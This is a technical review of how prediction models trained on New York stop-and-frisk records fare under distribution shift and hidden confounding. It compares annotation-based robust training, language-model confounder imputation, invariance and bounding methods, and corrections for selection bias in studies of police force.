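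Software then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had vectors close together. The distance between two answers' vectors replaced ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖ in the objective. To reduce noise, the researchers averaged the distances over two annotations per case. They also had each worker annotate many cases, since one person tends to use the same word for the same thing.

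The workers don't have to name the true hidden variable. Let f be a rule that translates true values into annotations, and g a rule that translates annotations back. If R* is the smallest worst-case loss that any model could achieve with the true variable, a model trained on the annotations exceeds it by at most

R* · (K_f K_g − 1) + (LM/α) · (A_f K_g + A_g)

K_f and K_g limit how much the translations stretch distances, and M is the largest possible loss. The first term is zero if distances between annotations are proportional to distances between true values. A_f and A_g measure how far the distribution of translated annotations is from the correct distribution for cases with the same inputs and outcome.

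For the stop records, this means that workers' annotations for Brooklyn stops should resemble each other and differ from those for Manhattan stops. If 30% of the arrests with a certain set of ticks took place in Brooklyn, about 30% of their annotations should be of the Brooklyn kind, even if no worker writes "Brooklyn". Small errors can matter a lot, because the bound multiplies the A terms by five when α is 20%. When the variable is truly hidden, nobody can calculate those terms, so the bound describes what good annotations would be like but can't be used to check whether a given set is good.

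### Upside-down digits and Brooklyn stops

The workers had an easier task with handwritten digits than with police stops. In the training set of 4,000 images, about 10% of the digits were upside down, another 10% had a part missing and the rest were unaltered. In the test set, every digit was upside down. Workers saw each training image with its correct label and described what had happened to it. The label helps because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

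For the policing experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used 2,000 training stops, 20% of them from Brooklyn. The workers read a short description of each stop, including the person's race and sex, the officer's observations and whether the officer made an arrest. They then wrote what they thought had led to the stop and to its result. One worker attributed an arrest to drug dealing. Another read about a Black man whom police had stopped after a call but not arrested, and suggested that the caller was racist.

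| Training method | Accuracy, upside-down digits | Accuracy, Brooklyn stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 60.5% |
| Other robust methods | 41–43% | no gain |
| UV-DRO, shuffled annotations | 42% | no gain |
| UV-DRO, workers' annotations | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO, true hidden variable | 52% | about 64% |

The last figure for Brooklyn is the result of ordinary training plus the usual gain from using the true borough, just under 4 points. That gain was similar for most of the training mixes. The other robust methods, which guarded against shifts in x alone or in x and y together, did worse than ordinary training in that experiment. In the digit experiment, using the true rotation helped most when upside-down images were rare, adding 15 points when they made up 5% of the training set.

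As a control, the researchers shuffled the annotations so that they were attached to the wrong cases, which removed the information but kept the method and its settings the same. In both tasks, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of annotations they shuffled. This is good evidence that the content of the annotations produced the gains.

### How much the Brooklyn result supports

Annotation yields only 15 more correct predictions per 1,000 stops. That is about two-fifths of the gain from using the true borough, although Srivastava and colleagues call it nearly half. The result also comes from a single set of annotated stops, only about 400 of them in Brooklyn.

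Accuracy near 60% is low and hard to interpret. In the 2008–2012 records, officers made an arrest in 6% of stops, so a model that always predicted "no arrest" would have been right about 94% of the time. The much lower scores suggest that the researchers tested the models on a sample in which far more stops, perhaps half, ended in arrest, though the paper does not mention this. If so, the models' predicted probabilities of arrest would be much too high for ordinary stops, and the gain in accuracy would not show that the models were better calibrated.

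Accuracy could stay low because of the change of borough or because the inputs predict arrests poorly in any borough. Training a model entirely on Brooklyn stops would help distinguish these explanations by showing how well the same tick-boxes can predict arrests without any shift. Srivastava and colleagues do not report that comparison. They also do not compare UV-DRO with giving the Brooklyn stops more weight, which anyone who knows the borough of each training stop could do.

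The choice of α also favoured the method in the annotated test. The method protects subgroups that make up at least α of the training data, and the researchers set α at 20%, exactly Brooklyn's share. Developers who don't know where people will use their model can't choose α this precisely. If they choose a much smaller α to be safe, training will concentrate on smaller groups, and predictions for everyone else may get worse.

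Srivastava and colleagues also checked whether the annotations contained information about location. They trained a separate model to tell which of the two boroughs each stop came from:

| Information given to the model | Accuracy in predicting the borough |
|---|---|
| Observed features | 61.3% |
| Observed features and words from the annotations | 64.8% |
| Observed features and whether there was an arrest | 65.9% |

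The researchers concluded that the annotations are more informative about location than the features alone. That is true, but the workers knew whether each stop had ended in an arrest, and adding that fact improved the prediction more than adding their annotations did. The annotations may therefore have helped mainly because they reflected whether there was an arrest. The workers also saw race and sex, which the models apparently did not receive, since the researchers removed everything except the 26 observations, according to the appendix. A better check would be to add the annotations to a model that already had arrest, race and sex.

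This objection applies more to the check than to the method, which needs only guesses that depend suitably on the inputs and the outcome. But it makes the words in the annotations harder to interpret. "Discrimination", "racist", "unrelated" and "cleared" were associated with Brooklyn, while "weapon", "gun", "gang" and "dangerous" were associated with Manhattan. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that such words could reveal hidden variables behind a spurious correlation. The same pattern could also appear if a larger share of the Manhattan stops ended in arrest and workers tended to explain arrests by crime and other stops by police error or racism.

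The workers had no way to find out what had happened, so some of their reasons were probably stereotypes. The shuffling test cannot detect this, because a stereotype that happens to match a difference between the boroughs would raise accuracy just as real knowledge would. The same stereotype might not hold in the Bronx. The experiment covers one pair of boroughs in one direction, so nobody knows how well the method works elsewhere.

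Even a large gain would have limited meaning, because the model predicts an officer's decision to arrest. Srivastava and colleagues call stops without an arrest "false positives", but an officer can have good grounds to stop someone and then find no reason for an arrest. A model that works better in Brooklyn has learned more about whom officers there arrest, and may have learned their biases too.

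### Language models in place of crowdworkers

Language models can now do the annotators' job at much lower cost. Recent studies suggest that they are good at naming plausible hidden variables but much less reliable at filling in those variables' values. None of the studies below tests them on police stops.

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026), four language models each had to name three hidden confounders for published health studies on topics such as smoking and back pain. All four gave medically plausible answers, but the test did not establish whether those variables had distorted the studies' results. *Hypothesizing Missing Causal Variables with LLMs* (Sheth, Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2024) found that older models, from the GPT-4 generation, were better at naming a missing step between a cause and its effect than at naming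 the cause itself. Location would be a missing cause in the stop records, so this weakness could matter there, though current models may no longer have it.

The closest counterpart to the crowdworkers' task is ProCI, a method from *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025). A language model names a hidden confounder, then uses each person's recorded features, treatment and outcome to estimate a probability distribution for that person's value. The program draws a value from that distribution. Asking the model for the values directly worked badly because many people got the same or nearly the same value.

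For a study of how job training affects employment, the language model suggested access to childcare, a criminal record and employment history as hidden confounders, all of which are sensible. But the effect on accuracy was mixed, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. Across two data sets, five estimation methods and two language models, ProCI reduced the error in 29 of 40 comparisons on held-out data and increased it in the other 11. With GPT-4o's guesses, one method's error in estimating the effect of job training fell from 0.149 to 0.040, while another's rose from 0.147 to 0.322.

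ProCI also tests whether it has added enough confounders, but the test is partly circular. It requires knowing what would have happened to each person under the other treatment, and the same language model that proposes the confounders supplies that answer. Agreement between the model's confounders and its predicted outcomes may only show that its outputs are consistent with each other. *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats narrower confidence intervals as a sign of less bias, but an estimate can be precise and still biased.

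Annotation is easier when the missing label describes something visible in the data, like the rotation of a digit. *LADDER* (2024) uses GPT-4o to suggest what an image classifier may wrongly rely on, labels the images automatically and retrains the classifier on a balanced set. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) finds misleading patterns in text, checks whether a classifier uses them, and uses them to define groups for retraining. Both avoid human annotation, but neither would recover a fact that is absent from the text or image, such as how many officers were on patrol.

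Another approach skips the hidden variable and uses a language model to estimate the effect of each recorded feature. *What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) gives the model sentences such as "The impact of smoking on stroke is" and compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. These probabilities provide a regression's starting estimates, which are then adjusted using the training data. Across 15 data sets with certain groups deliberately left out, this recovered 42% of the lost performance on average.

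Part of such a gain may have little to do with the shift. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) used a similar method on five data sets and reduced the error in the new setting on four of them, by up to 7.9%. On three data sets, however, the language model's estimates helped just as much in the original setting, because they had improved the regression in general. As a control, Langseth and colleagues assigned the estimates to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random, much as Srivastava and colleagues shuffled their annotations. The results indicated that the benefit came from the language model's information about each feature.

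Language models can also help identify learned relationships that look wrong, but not yet reliably. *INCONVENIENT* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) built about 15,500 biased training samples from 200 data sets and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the regression weights learned from 300 of them. The five features it rated most suspicious included, on average, 37% of the five that the bias had changed most, compared with 17% for random guessing. Haiku 4.5 is a small model and more than a year old, so stronger models may do better. For the stop records, a language model would need to know how a tick-box relates to arrests in a particular borough, which is much less documented than how smoking relates to disease.

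A model can also be given information about the new place, though a few outcomes from there may help more. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained on one US state in another, across 7,650 combinations of states and tasks. Using a language model to turn each person's record into a vector gave inconsistent gains, but results improved when the researchers adjusted the models with 32 labelled examples from the new state. On one task, adding Wikipedia's description of each state's economy raised a combined measure of precision and recall by a further 1.4 points on average. A police department moving a model from Manhattan to Brooklyn could easily obtain a few dozen Brooklyn outcomes.

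If nobody can guess the hidden variable, it may still be possible to limit the damage it could do. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, make the same basic assumption as Srivastava and colleagues, that the shift would be harmless to someone who could see every relevant variable. They estimate a model's loss in the new setting from the observed variables and then add a margin for the hidden ones:

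worst-case loss = estimated loss + ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The data determine σ, which measures how poorly the observed variables predict the model's loss, and ν, which measures how much the two settings differ in those variables. The other three terms describe the hidden variables. C_Y is how much they would help predict the loss, C_D is how much they would help explain the difference between the settings, and ρ is how strongly those two contributions are correlated. Researchers have to assume values for these three, but can use the strength of observed variables as a guide. In experiments on text, training against this worst case gave better results in the new setting than standard corrections did. The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, so for the stop records it would require Brooklyn's forms but not their outcomes.

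## When does robust training help, and when does a model need more information?

Robust training can improve predictions for a group only if the training data contain a pattern that holds in that group and that ordinary training missed because it favoured patterns from everyone else. New York's records of weapon stops seem to contain few such patterns. Models trained only on the groups with the lowest precision did no better for those groups, which suggests that better predictions would require facts missing from the form.

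### Training only on the groups with the worst results

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets on which models do much worse in new hospitals, regions or other settings than in familiar ones. They also considered New York's stop records but left them out because the differences between groups did not come from a distribution shift.

Their model is a logistic regression that predicts whether a stop for suspected weapon possession will turn up a weapon. It uses 29 features that an officer could know before the stop, such as the stated reasons and whether the officer was responding to a radio call. The researchers removed race and the local hit rate. They trained on stops from 2009 and 2010 and tested on stops from 2011 and 2012. They set a single citywide threshold so that the selected stops included 60% of all the weapons found, then calculated precision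 for each group.

Precision was lowest for Black people and in the Bronx. Koh and colleagues tested whether the model had learned too little about these groups by comparing a model trained on 155,929 stops of Black people with one trained on the same number of stops of people of all races. They made the same comparison between 69,129 stops from the Bronx and 69,129 from the whole city.

| Group tested | Trained on everyone | Trained only on Black people |
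|---|---|---|
| Black | 13.5% | 13.1% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 17.4% |
| White | 36.2% | 36.0% |

| Borough tested | Trained on the whole city | Trained only on the Bronx |
|---|---|---|
| Bronx | 7.5% | 7.4% |
| Staten Island | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Brooklyn | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Queens | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| Manhattan | 22.4% | 20.7% |

If under-representation caused the low precision, training on the group alone should have raised it, but precision did not improve. The race comparison is a weak test of this because stops of Black people already made up about 64% of the full training set. The Bronx comparison is a stronger test because only about 29% of the full set came from the Bronx. The Bronx-only model therefore trained on roughly three and a half times as many Bronx stops as the citywide model, yet its precision was no higher.

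The Bronx-only model did slightly worse in Manhattan, so the boroughs' patterns probably differ a little. Koh and colleagues concluded that stops of some groups are "intrinsically noisier", possibly because of biased policing, and that better predictions might require more features. They did not try robust training on these records because training on the group itself had not helped.

### How much of the gap comes from hit rates

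Precision depends on how common weapons are as well as on how well the model detects them. Suppose a model selects 60% of the people who have a weapon and 10% of those who do not. If 2.5% of the people stopped have a weapon, the model's precision is 13%. If 11% have one, its precision is 43%, even though the model detects weapons equally well in both cases.

Those two rates are the hit rates that Goel and colleagues found for Black and white people in 2011 and 2012. The difference between them could account for the whole gap in precision between the two groups. Being selected by the model raised the odds of a weapon about sixfold for Black and Hispanic people and 4.6-fold for white people.

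That doesn't mean the model is better at ranking stops of Black people. When a group has a low hit rate, a citywide threshold tends to select only its most suspicious-looking stops, which raises the ratio. A measure of ranking within each group, such as the AUC, would be fairer. Noisier records may still be part of the explanation, but the difference in precision is poor evidence that they are.

### Why Brooklyn and the Bronx gave different answers

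Srivastava and colleagues found that accuracy in Brooklyn rose when robust training used the true boroughs, which suggests there was a shift to correct. Their experiment differs from the Bronx comparison in almost every way.

| | Brooklyn (Srivastava and colleagues) | The Bronx (Koh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Arrest | Weapon found |
| Inputs | 26 or 27 officer observations | 29 features, including radio runs |
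| Training stops | 2,000 | 69,129 |
| Training mix | 10–60% Brooklyn, the rest Manhattan | Whole city, or only the Bronx |
| Measure | Accuracy | Precision at 60% recall |
| Gain | Just under 4 points from using the true borough | None from training only on the Bronx |

Accuracy and precision at 60% recall respond to different errors. If a model's scores are all too high by the same amount, its precision at 60% recall stays the same because the threshold rises with the scores. Its accuracy can fall because some predictions cross the fixed line between "arrest" and "no arrest". Accuracy can therefore reveal a problem that precision at 60% recall does not when arrests are more common in one borough than in the other.

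The earlier example of two areas shows that large errors in predicted probabilities may not affect that measure. In area B, the hit rate was 2% with or without a tick, but the pooled model predicted 8.4% for unticked stops. A model trained only on B would correctly predict 2%. Yet both models would have a precision of 2% in B, whichever stops they selected. The Bronx result therefore suggests that the citywide model ranks Bronx stops about as well as these features allow, but its predicted probabilities there could still be badly wrong.

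The outcome being predicted may also matter. An arrest depends on the officer's discretion and perhaps on the borough's practice, so the relation between the ticked boxes and arrests probably varies more between places than the relation between the boxes and weapons. The amount of data may matter too, because robust training has the best chance of helping when a group is rare. The training set in the annotated Brooklyn experiment had only about 400 Brooklyn stops, while the citywide sample in the other study had nearly 20,000 from the Bronx.

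The two results are compatible, but nobody has established which difference explains them. A good first step would be to repeat the Bronx comparison with arrest as the outcome and measure accuracy and calibration.

### A test for telling the two problems apart

Let L(S→T) be the average loss in place T of a model trained in place S. The increase in loss when the model moves from S to T has two parts:

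L(S→T) − L(S→S) = [L(S→T) − L(T→T)] + [L(T→T) − L(S→S)]

The first bracket measures how much worse the model predicts in T because it was trained elsewhere. Robust training or training on outcomes from T might reduce it. The second bracket measures how much harder the outcome is to predict in T, even for a model trained there. Reducing it usually takes better inputs.

Suppose a model trained in Manhattan is wrong on 20% of Manhattan stops and 35% of Brooklyn stops, while a model trained in Brooklyn is wrong on 33% of Brooklyn stops. Only 2 points of the 15-point increase in the Manhattan model's error come from the shift. If the Brooklyn model were wrong on 22% of Brooklyn stops, the shift would account for 13 points.

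For a fair comparison, both models need the same inputs, the same method and the same number of training cases. The tester should use a loss that penalises wrong probabilities, such as log loss, and also compare rankings. If the model trained in T does no better, the tester should add a candidate variable, such as the precinct, and see whether the loss falls. If no available variable helps, the missing information may not have been recorded, or the outcome may be hard to predict.

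The test needs outcomes from the new place, and its two parts can have the same cause. In the two-area example, one model can't be right in both areas when the area is hidden. Training only on B corrects the predictions for B but makes those for A worse. Adding the area as an input corrects the predictions for both areas, so more information can be the best remedy even when the problem is a shift.

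### How often the relation changes between places

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They divided a model's error in the new setting by the lowest error a model of the same type could achieve there, and subtracted one. The result was small in several standard fairness data sets, including COMPAS, when they trained on the largest group by race and sex and tested on the smallest. This resembles the finding that training only on stops of Black people brought no gain.

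Accuracy fell much more when a model trained in one place was used in another. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of settings in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In at least 80% of these pairs, they attributed most of the fall to a change in p(y|x), the relation between recorded features and outcomes. To separate this from a change in the inputs, they compared the two places on the kinds of cases common to both. If people with the same recorded features have different outcomes in the two places, the relation has changed.

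| Move | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to a change in p(y\|x) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The researchers created the last shift artificially by changing the mix of ages. They suspect that p(y|x) changes so often in tabular data because important variables are missing, whereas a photograph usually contains most of the information needed to label it. Stop forms leave out a great deal, so the same explanation could apply. The 80% figure may not apply to stop records, because it comes from census and traffic data and only from pairs with a large fall in accuracy.

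Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure such changes on eight data sets by estimating how much information the place provides about the outcome once the inputs are known. Seven of the eight estimates are about 2, which is impossible because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information. The estimates are therefore not useful evidence of how large the changes are.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, found that accuracy in new settings rose linearly with accuracy in familiar ones across 15 prediction tasks, and that models lost more accuracy when the frequency of the outcome changed more. But Liu and colleagues found that the relation between the two accuracies was weak where p(y|x) changed a lot. Accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico, compared with 84% for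 the artificial age shift.

Newer models have not solved the problem. Tabular foundation models learn from many data sets before making predictions for a new table. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them and found that their accuracy on familiar data was related to their accuracy under a shift, much as with older models. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compared one such model with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of shift, and its lead was larger when p(y|x) changed. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) notes that research on distribution shift still focuses on images and text.

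### Robust training with known groups

Group-robust training, often called group DRO, minimises the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. The developer must know which group each training case belongs to, and the cases the model is used on should come from the same groups, though the proportions can differ.

Group DRO did better than ordinary training on one of the ten WILDS data sets, a collection of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. Accuracy for the worst group, a small minority of the training data, rose from 56% to 70%. Group DRO scored lower than ordinary training on the other nine, though some of the differences were within the variation between training runs.

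New York's records include race and borough, so the group labels are available. But group-robust training makes the questionable assumption that a high loss means the model has neglected a group. In the two-area example, weapons are harder to predict in area A because a 10% chance leaves more uncertainty than a 2% chance. Area A would have the higher loss under any reasonable model, so group-robust training would fit A alone and predict 10% everywhere. This removes the false effect of the tick but makes the predictions for B five times too high. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group would avoid the problem.

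Some relevant groups are also unrecorded. Nobody can directly protect stops in Impact Zones, for example, without knowing which stops took place there.

### Looking for a relation that holds everywhere

Invariance methods use data from several places, called environments, to find a relation between inputs and outcome that is the same in all of them. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) searches for a version of the inputs for which a single prediction rule is the best possible in every environment. Another method, VREX, penalises differences in a model's loss between environments.

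These methods need environments that differ enough to expose unstable patterns, and some useful relation must hold in all of them. The second condition is doubtful in the stop records. Goel and colleagues built a scoring rule that gave a suspicious object the same number of points everywhere, and it worked well only with a different threshold for each area. The amount the object adds to the score may be fairly stable, but the chance of finding a weapon varies between areas, and IRM requires the whole prediction rule to stay the same.

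*Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) allows for hidden confounding by looking for combinations of inputs that the confounding does not affect. It assumes a linear model in which such combinations exist. That assumption is a poor fit for stop records in which a ticked box has different effects in different precincts.

Reddy and colleagues compared several methods on eight of the TableShift data sets:

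| Method | Accuracy in familiar settings | Accuracy in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, ordinary training | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| VREX | 59.7% | 63.1% |

These results are averages over five random choices of settings for each method, without tuning, so they may understate how well the robust methods could perform with carefully chosen settings. Liu and colleagues also found that the results of robust training depended heavily on the settings. Still, robust methods did not consistently beat ordinary training in either study.

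The table also shows why the gap between familiar and new settings is a bad target. VREX has the smallest gap and the lowest accuracy in both settings. Gardner and colleagues likewise found that robust methods could narrow the gap, but with lower accuracy on familiar data.

Reddy and colleagues attribute these results to hidden confounding and argue that a model should learn relations specific to each environment. They derive a formula that equates the information in a model's predictions with two terms:

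information in the predictions = information the features provide within environments − information the model leaves unused

The formula does not always hold. In the second version of the two-area example, a tick provides about a quarter more information about weapons in the pooled data than within the areas, because it also helps reveal the area. The advice to learn local relations is still sensible for stop records, but the benchmark results support it better than the derivation does.

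### Using an imperfect sign of the hidden variable

A proxy, in this kind of research, is a recorded variable that carries some information about the hidden one. Suppose ticked stops have a hit rate of 10% on one kind of street and 2% on another, and nobody recorded the kind of street. A survey does record which streets are busy. Busy streets account for 30% of stops on the first kind and 80% on the second. Two precincts have different mixtures of the two kinds:

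| | Ticked stops on busy streets | Hit rate for ticked stops |
|---|---|---|
| Precinct 1 | 70% | 3.6% |
| Precinct 2 | 40% | 8.4% |

The analyst looks for two numbers, h(busy) and h(quiet), that reproduce both hit rates:

0.7 · h(busy) + 0.3 · h(quiet) = 3.6%

0.4 · h(busy) + 0.6 · h(quiet) = 8.4%

The solution is h(busy) = −1.2% and h(quiet) = 14.8%, and the rule h is called a bridge function. Together these values predict the hit rate in a third precinct, although they are not hit rates themselves and one is negative. If half of the precinct's ticked stops are on busy streets, the prediction is 0.5 × (−1.2%) + 0.5 × 14.8% = 6.8%. This is correct because the precinct must have 60% of its ticked stops on the first kind of street and 40% on the second. The analyst did not need to know which streets were of which kind.

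The method assumes that only the mix of streets changes between precincts, and that busyness is related to weapons and ticked boxes only through the kind of street. It also usually requires completeness, meaning the proxy distinguishes all the relevant values of the hidden variable. If a third kind of street were busy as often as the second but had a hit rate of 6%, the calculation could fail.

In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) relax the last condition. They group together hidden values that the proxy cannot distinguish, and show that the right predictor can still be found if the training environments mix these groups in sufficiently different ways. Their algorithm chooses the environments in which to collect more proxy data, and it had lower error than earlier methods on synthetic and partly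 synthetic data. But the proxy must still detect the differences that matter for the outcome, which they acknowledge cannot be tested directly. They give the annotations that Srivastava and colleagues collected as an example of a noisy or weak proxy.

*Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) notes that proxies may influence the outcome. In stop records, the outcome can also influence a proxy. An officer who has just found a gun may be more likely to tick "high crime area", which would make that box an invalid proxy for the neighbourhood. The 2013 court ruling creates a different problem. If officers began to demand stronger evidence on every kind of street, then the mix of streets was not the only thing that changed in the records.

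### Limiting what the hidden variable could do

Bounding methods assume a limit on the hidden variable's influence and calculate the range of results consistent with that limit, without trying to recover the variable itself. The marginal sensitivity model, for example, limits how far a hidden variable can change a person's odds of receiving a treatment, such as a frisk. If people with certain recorded features have even odds of being frisked and the limit, Λ, is 2, an individual's true odds may be anywhere from 1:2 to 2:1.

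*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) applies a similar limit to outcomes. For people with the same features, the probability of each outcome in the new place must be between 1/Λ and Λ times its probability in the old one. If ticked stops have a hit rate of 3.6% in training and Λ is 2, their hit rate elsewhere must be between 1.8% and 7.2%. This range includes area B's 2% but not area A's 10%. Including both requires a Λ of about 2.8, which widens the range to 1.3% to 10%. Because that range includes rates above and below 5%, a department that discourages stops with a hit rate below 5% couldn't use it to decide whether to make ticked stops.

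Policymakers cannot estimate Λ from the data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) says that they choose it based on their prior beliefs about the confounding. A recorded variable can serve as a guide, but in New York even this suggests a wide range of values. The extra weight on "suspicious clothing" in precinct 69 multiplies the odds of finding a weapon by 0.27, so a hidden variable with that much influence would violate a limit of 2.

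According to *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions* (2026), confounding is most harmful where there is the least data. For comparisons between races, this includes precincts where police stopped very few white people. Bounds are most useful for checking an existing conclusion, as Jung and colleagues did with frisk rates, and less useful for improving a prediction.

### Recording the missing variable

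Collecting the hidden variable can help more than changing how the model is trained. When Liu and colleagues applied an income model trained in California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%. After they added a person's ability to speak English as an input, it fell only from 81.8% to 79.7%. The new variable made almost no difference in California, so a developer who tested the model only there would have seen little reason to include it.

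To find where more information was needed, researchers trained one model in each place and looked for the groups for whom the two models' predictions differed most. With XGBoost, these were mainly college-educated women over 30 who worked roughly full time in fields such as management, finance and education. A developer could then collect more outcome data for this group, or look for factors that determine their income but are missing from the census table.

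English ability may help predict income partly by identifying Californians whose circumstances resemble those of people in Puerto Rico, so it may not explain the difference in income by itself. That is good enough for this prediction, but English ability might not help in another state.

The choice of inputs mattered in the eight TableShift data sets too. Reddy and colleagues report that XGBoost was 69.9% accurate in new settings when it used only inputs that clearly cause the outcome, and 77.0% accurate when it used all available inputs. This difference is larger than the one between XGBoost and group DRO.

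For the stop records, precinct is the easiest variable to add, but it is useless in a place the training data do not cover, so Koh and colleagues left it out of their borough comparison. Patrol intensity, or a description of what the officer saw on video, would be more likely to be useful there. Even these might not account for the whole shift if officers in the two places decide differently whom to stop.

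### Does a fairness guarantee survive the move?

A model trained to meet a fairness criterion in one place can fail to meet it in another. One common criterion is equalized odds. If the model predicts whether someone has a weapon, equalized odds requires it to select the same share of armed people in every racial group. The share of unarmed people it selects must also be the same in every group.

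*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that a model that satisfies equalized odds still satisfies it when the share of people who are armed changes by different amounts in different groups. This holds as long as, within each group, the distribution of recorded features stays the same among armed people and among unarmed people. The model then selects the same shares of armed and unarmed people in each group as before.

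The same is true of any criterion that depends only on how the model treats armed and unarmed people within each group, such as equality of opportunity, which compares only the armed people. The theorem does not cover criteria that also depend on how common weapons are. In the earlier example, a model selected 60% of armed people and 10% of unarmed people. If the hit rate rises from 2.5% to 11%, those shares stay the same, but precision rises from 13% to 43% and the share of all stops that the model selects rises from 11% to 16%. If this happens in only one racial group, the groups no longer have equal precision or equal selection rates.

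The theorem's condition probably failed in New York when weapon stops fell by 88% and the hit rate rose from 3% to 11%. It would have held if the drop in stops of unarmed people had been random. More likely, officers gave up the stops with the weakest grounds, so the unarmed people they still stopped looked more suspicious on the form. A model trained on the earlier stops would then select a larger share of the unarmed people stopped. If officers had been stopping Black people on weaker evidence, as Goel and colleagues concluded, this share would probably rise most for Black people, and a model that had satisfied equalized odds would no longer satisfy it.

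## What goes wrong when people who were never stopped are missing from the data?

A stop record exists only because an officer stopped someone and reported it. Everything that influenced the decision to stop them, recorded or not, affects the correlations in the records. A model trained on these records can be wrong about people who were never stopped, even if it is right about those who were. An analysis of what officers do after a stop can also miss discrimination that began before it.

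### How selection creates and hides associations

*Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented table of nine people, six of whom appear in police records. Among all nine, three of the five young people and two of the four older people are high-risk, so age is a poor guide to risk. Among the six in the records, all three young people are high-risk, and one of the three older people is. The records leave out two low-risk young people and one high-risk older person, so a model trained on them would learn that youth predicts crime.

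In the same paper's causal graph, race and drug use are unrelated in the population. Race and neighbourhood both influence whom the police record, and neighbourhood is related to drug use through income, education and jobs. Being recorded is therefore a collider, so race can become correlated with drug use among the people in the records.

Selection can also hide an association. Suppose officers see 1,000 Black people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 100 are committing a serious crime and 900 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing a serious crime, as well as 100 of the Black jaywalkers but none of the white ones.

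| People stopped | Stops | Uses of force | Share of stops with force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, serious crime | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black, jaywalking | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Black, total | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| White, serious crime | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Officers used force against 5% of all the Black people they saw and 3% of the white people. But the stop records alone make it seem that officers treat white people more harshly, since they show force in 30% of stops of white people and 25% of stops of Black people. Stops of Black jaywalkers rarely involved force, which lowered the rate for Black people.

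### Uses of force that began with a discriminatory stop

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) argues that New York's records hide bias in this way. It starts with all encounters, meaning every occasion on which an officer sees someone. In some encounters the officer would stop a person of any race, and in others only a person from a minority. The stop records for white people contain only the first kind, while those for Black and Hispanic people contain both, and nobody can tell from a stop form which kind it describes.

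Let ρ be the share of stops of minority people that officers would not have made if the person had been white. The average effect of race on force, among the minority people whom officers stopped, is then

effect = (minority force rate − white force rate) + ρ · white force rate

Both force rates are shares of stops. In the example, ρ is 50%, so the effect is −5 + 0.5 × 30 = 10 percentage points, or 20 uses of force in 200 stops. This is correct because officers used force 50 times in those stops and would have used it 30 times if the same 200 people had been white.

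The formula assumes that officers report every encounter in which they use force, and that they never stop a white person whom they would have ignored if that person were Black or Hispanic. The second assumption probably has exceptions, such as white people whom officers suspect of visiting a Black neighbourhood to buy drugs, but Knox and colleagues got similar results after leaving out all drug stops. A stronger assumption is that, once the analysis accounts for the recorded circumstances, officers meet people of different races in equivalent situations. Nobody can test this without data on the people whom officers saw and did not stop.

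Knox and colleagues couldn't calculate ρ from the records either, so they took it from earlier research. The stop rates that Gelman and colleagues estimated imply that ρ is about 32% for Black people. The hit rates from Goel and colleagues, 2.5% for Black people and 3.8% for similarly situated white people, imply that it is at least 34%. If none of the extra stops of Black people turned up a weapon, they would have to make up 34% of all stops of Black people to bring the hit rate down from 3.8% to 2.5%. If some did turn up weapons, the extra stops would have to make up a larger share.

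Knox and colleagues then reanalysed about 5 million stops from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had used in a 2019 study of police use of force. Officers used force against Black and Hispanic people 779,894 times in these stops, counting any physical contact as force.

| Force against Black and Hispanic people | Uncorrected (ρ = 0) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Share that would not have happened to a white person | 10% | 39% |
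| Officers laid hands on someone because of race | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Officers handcuffed someone because of race | 10,000 | 56,000 |

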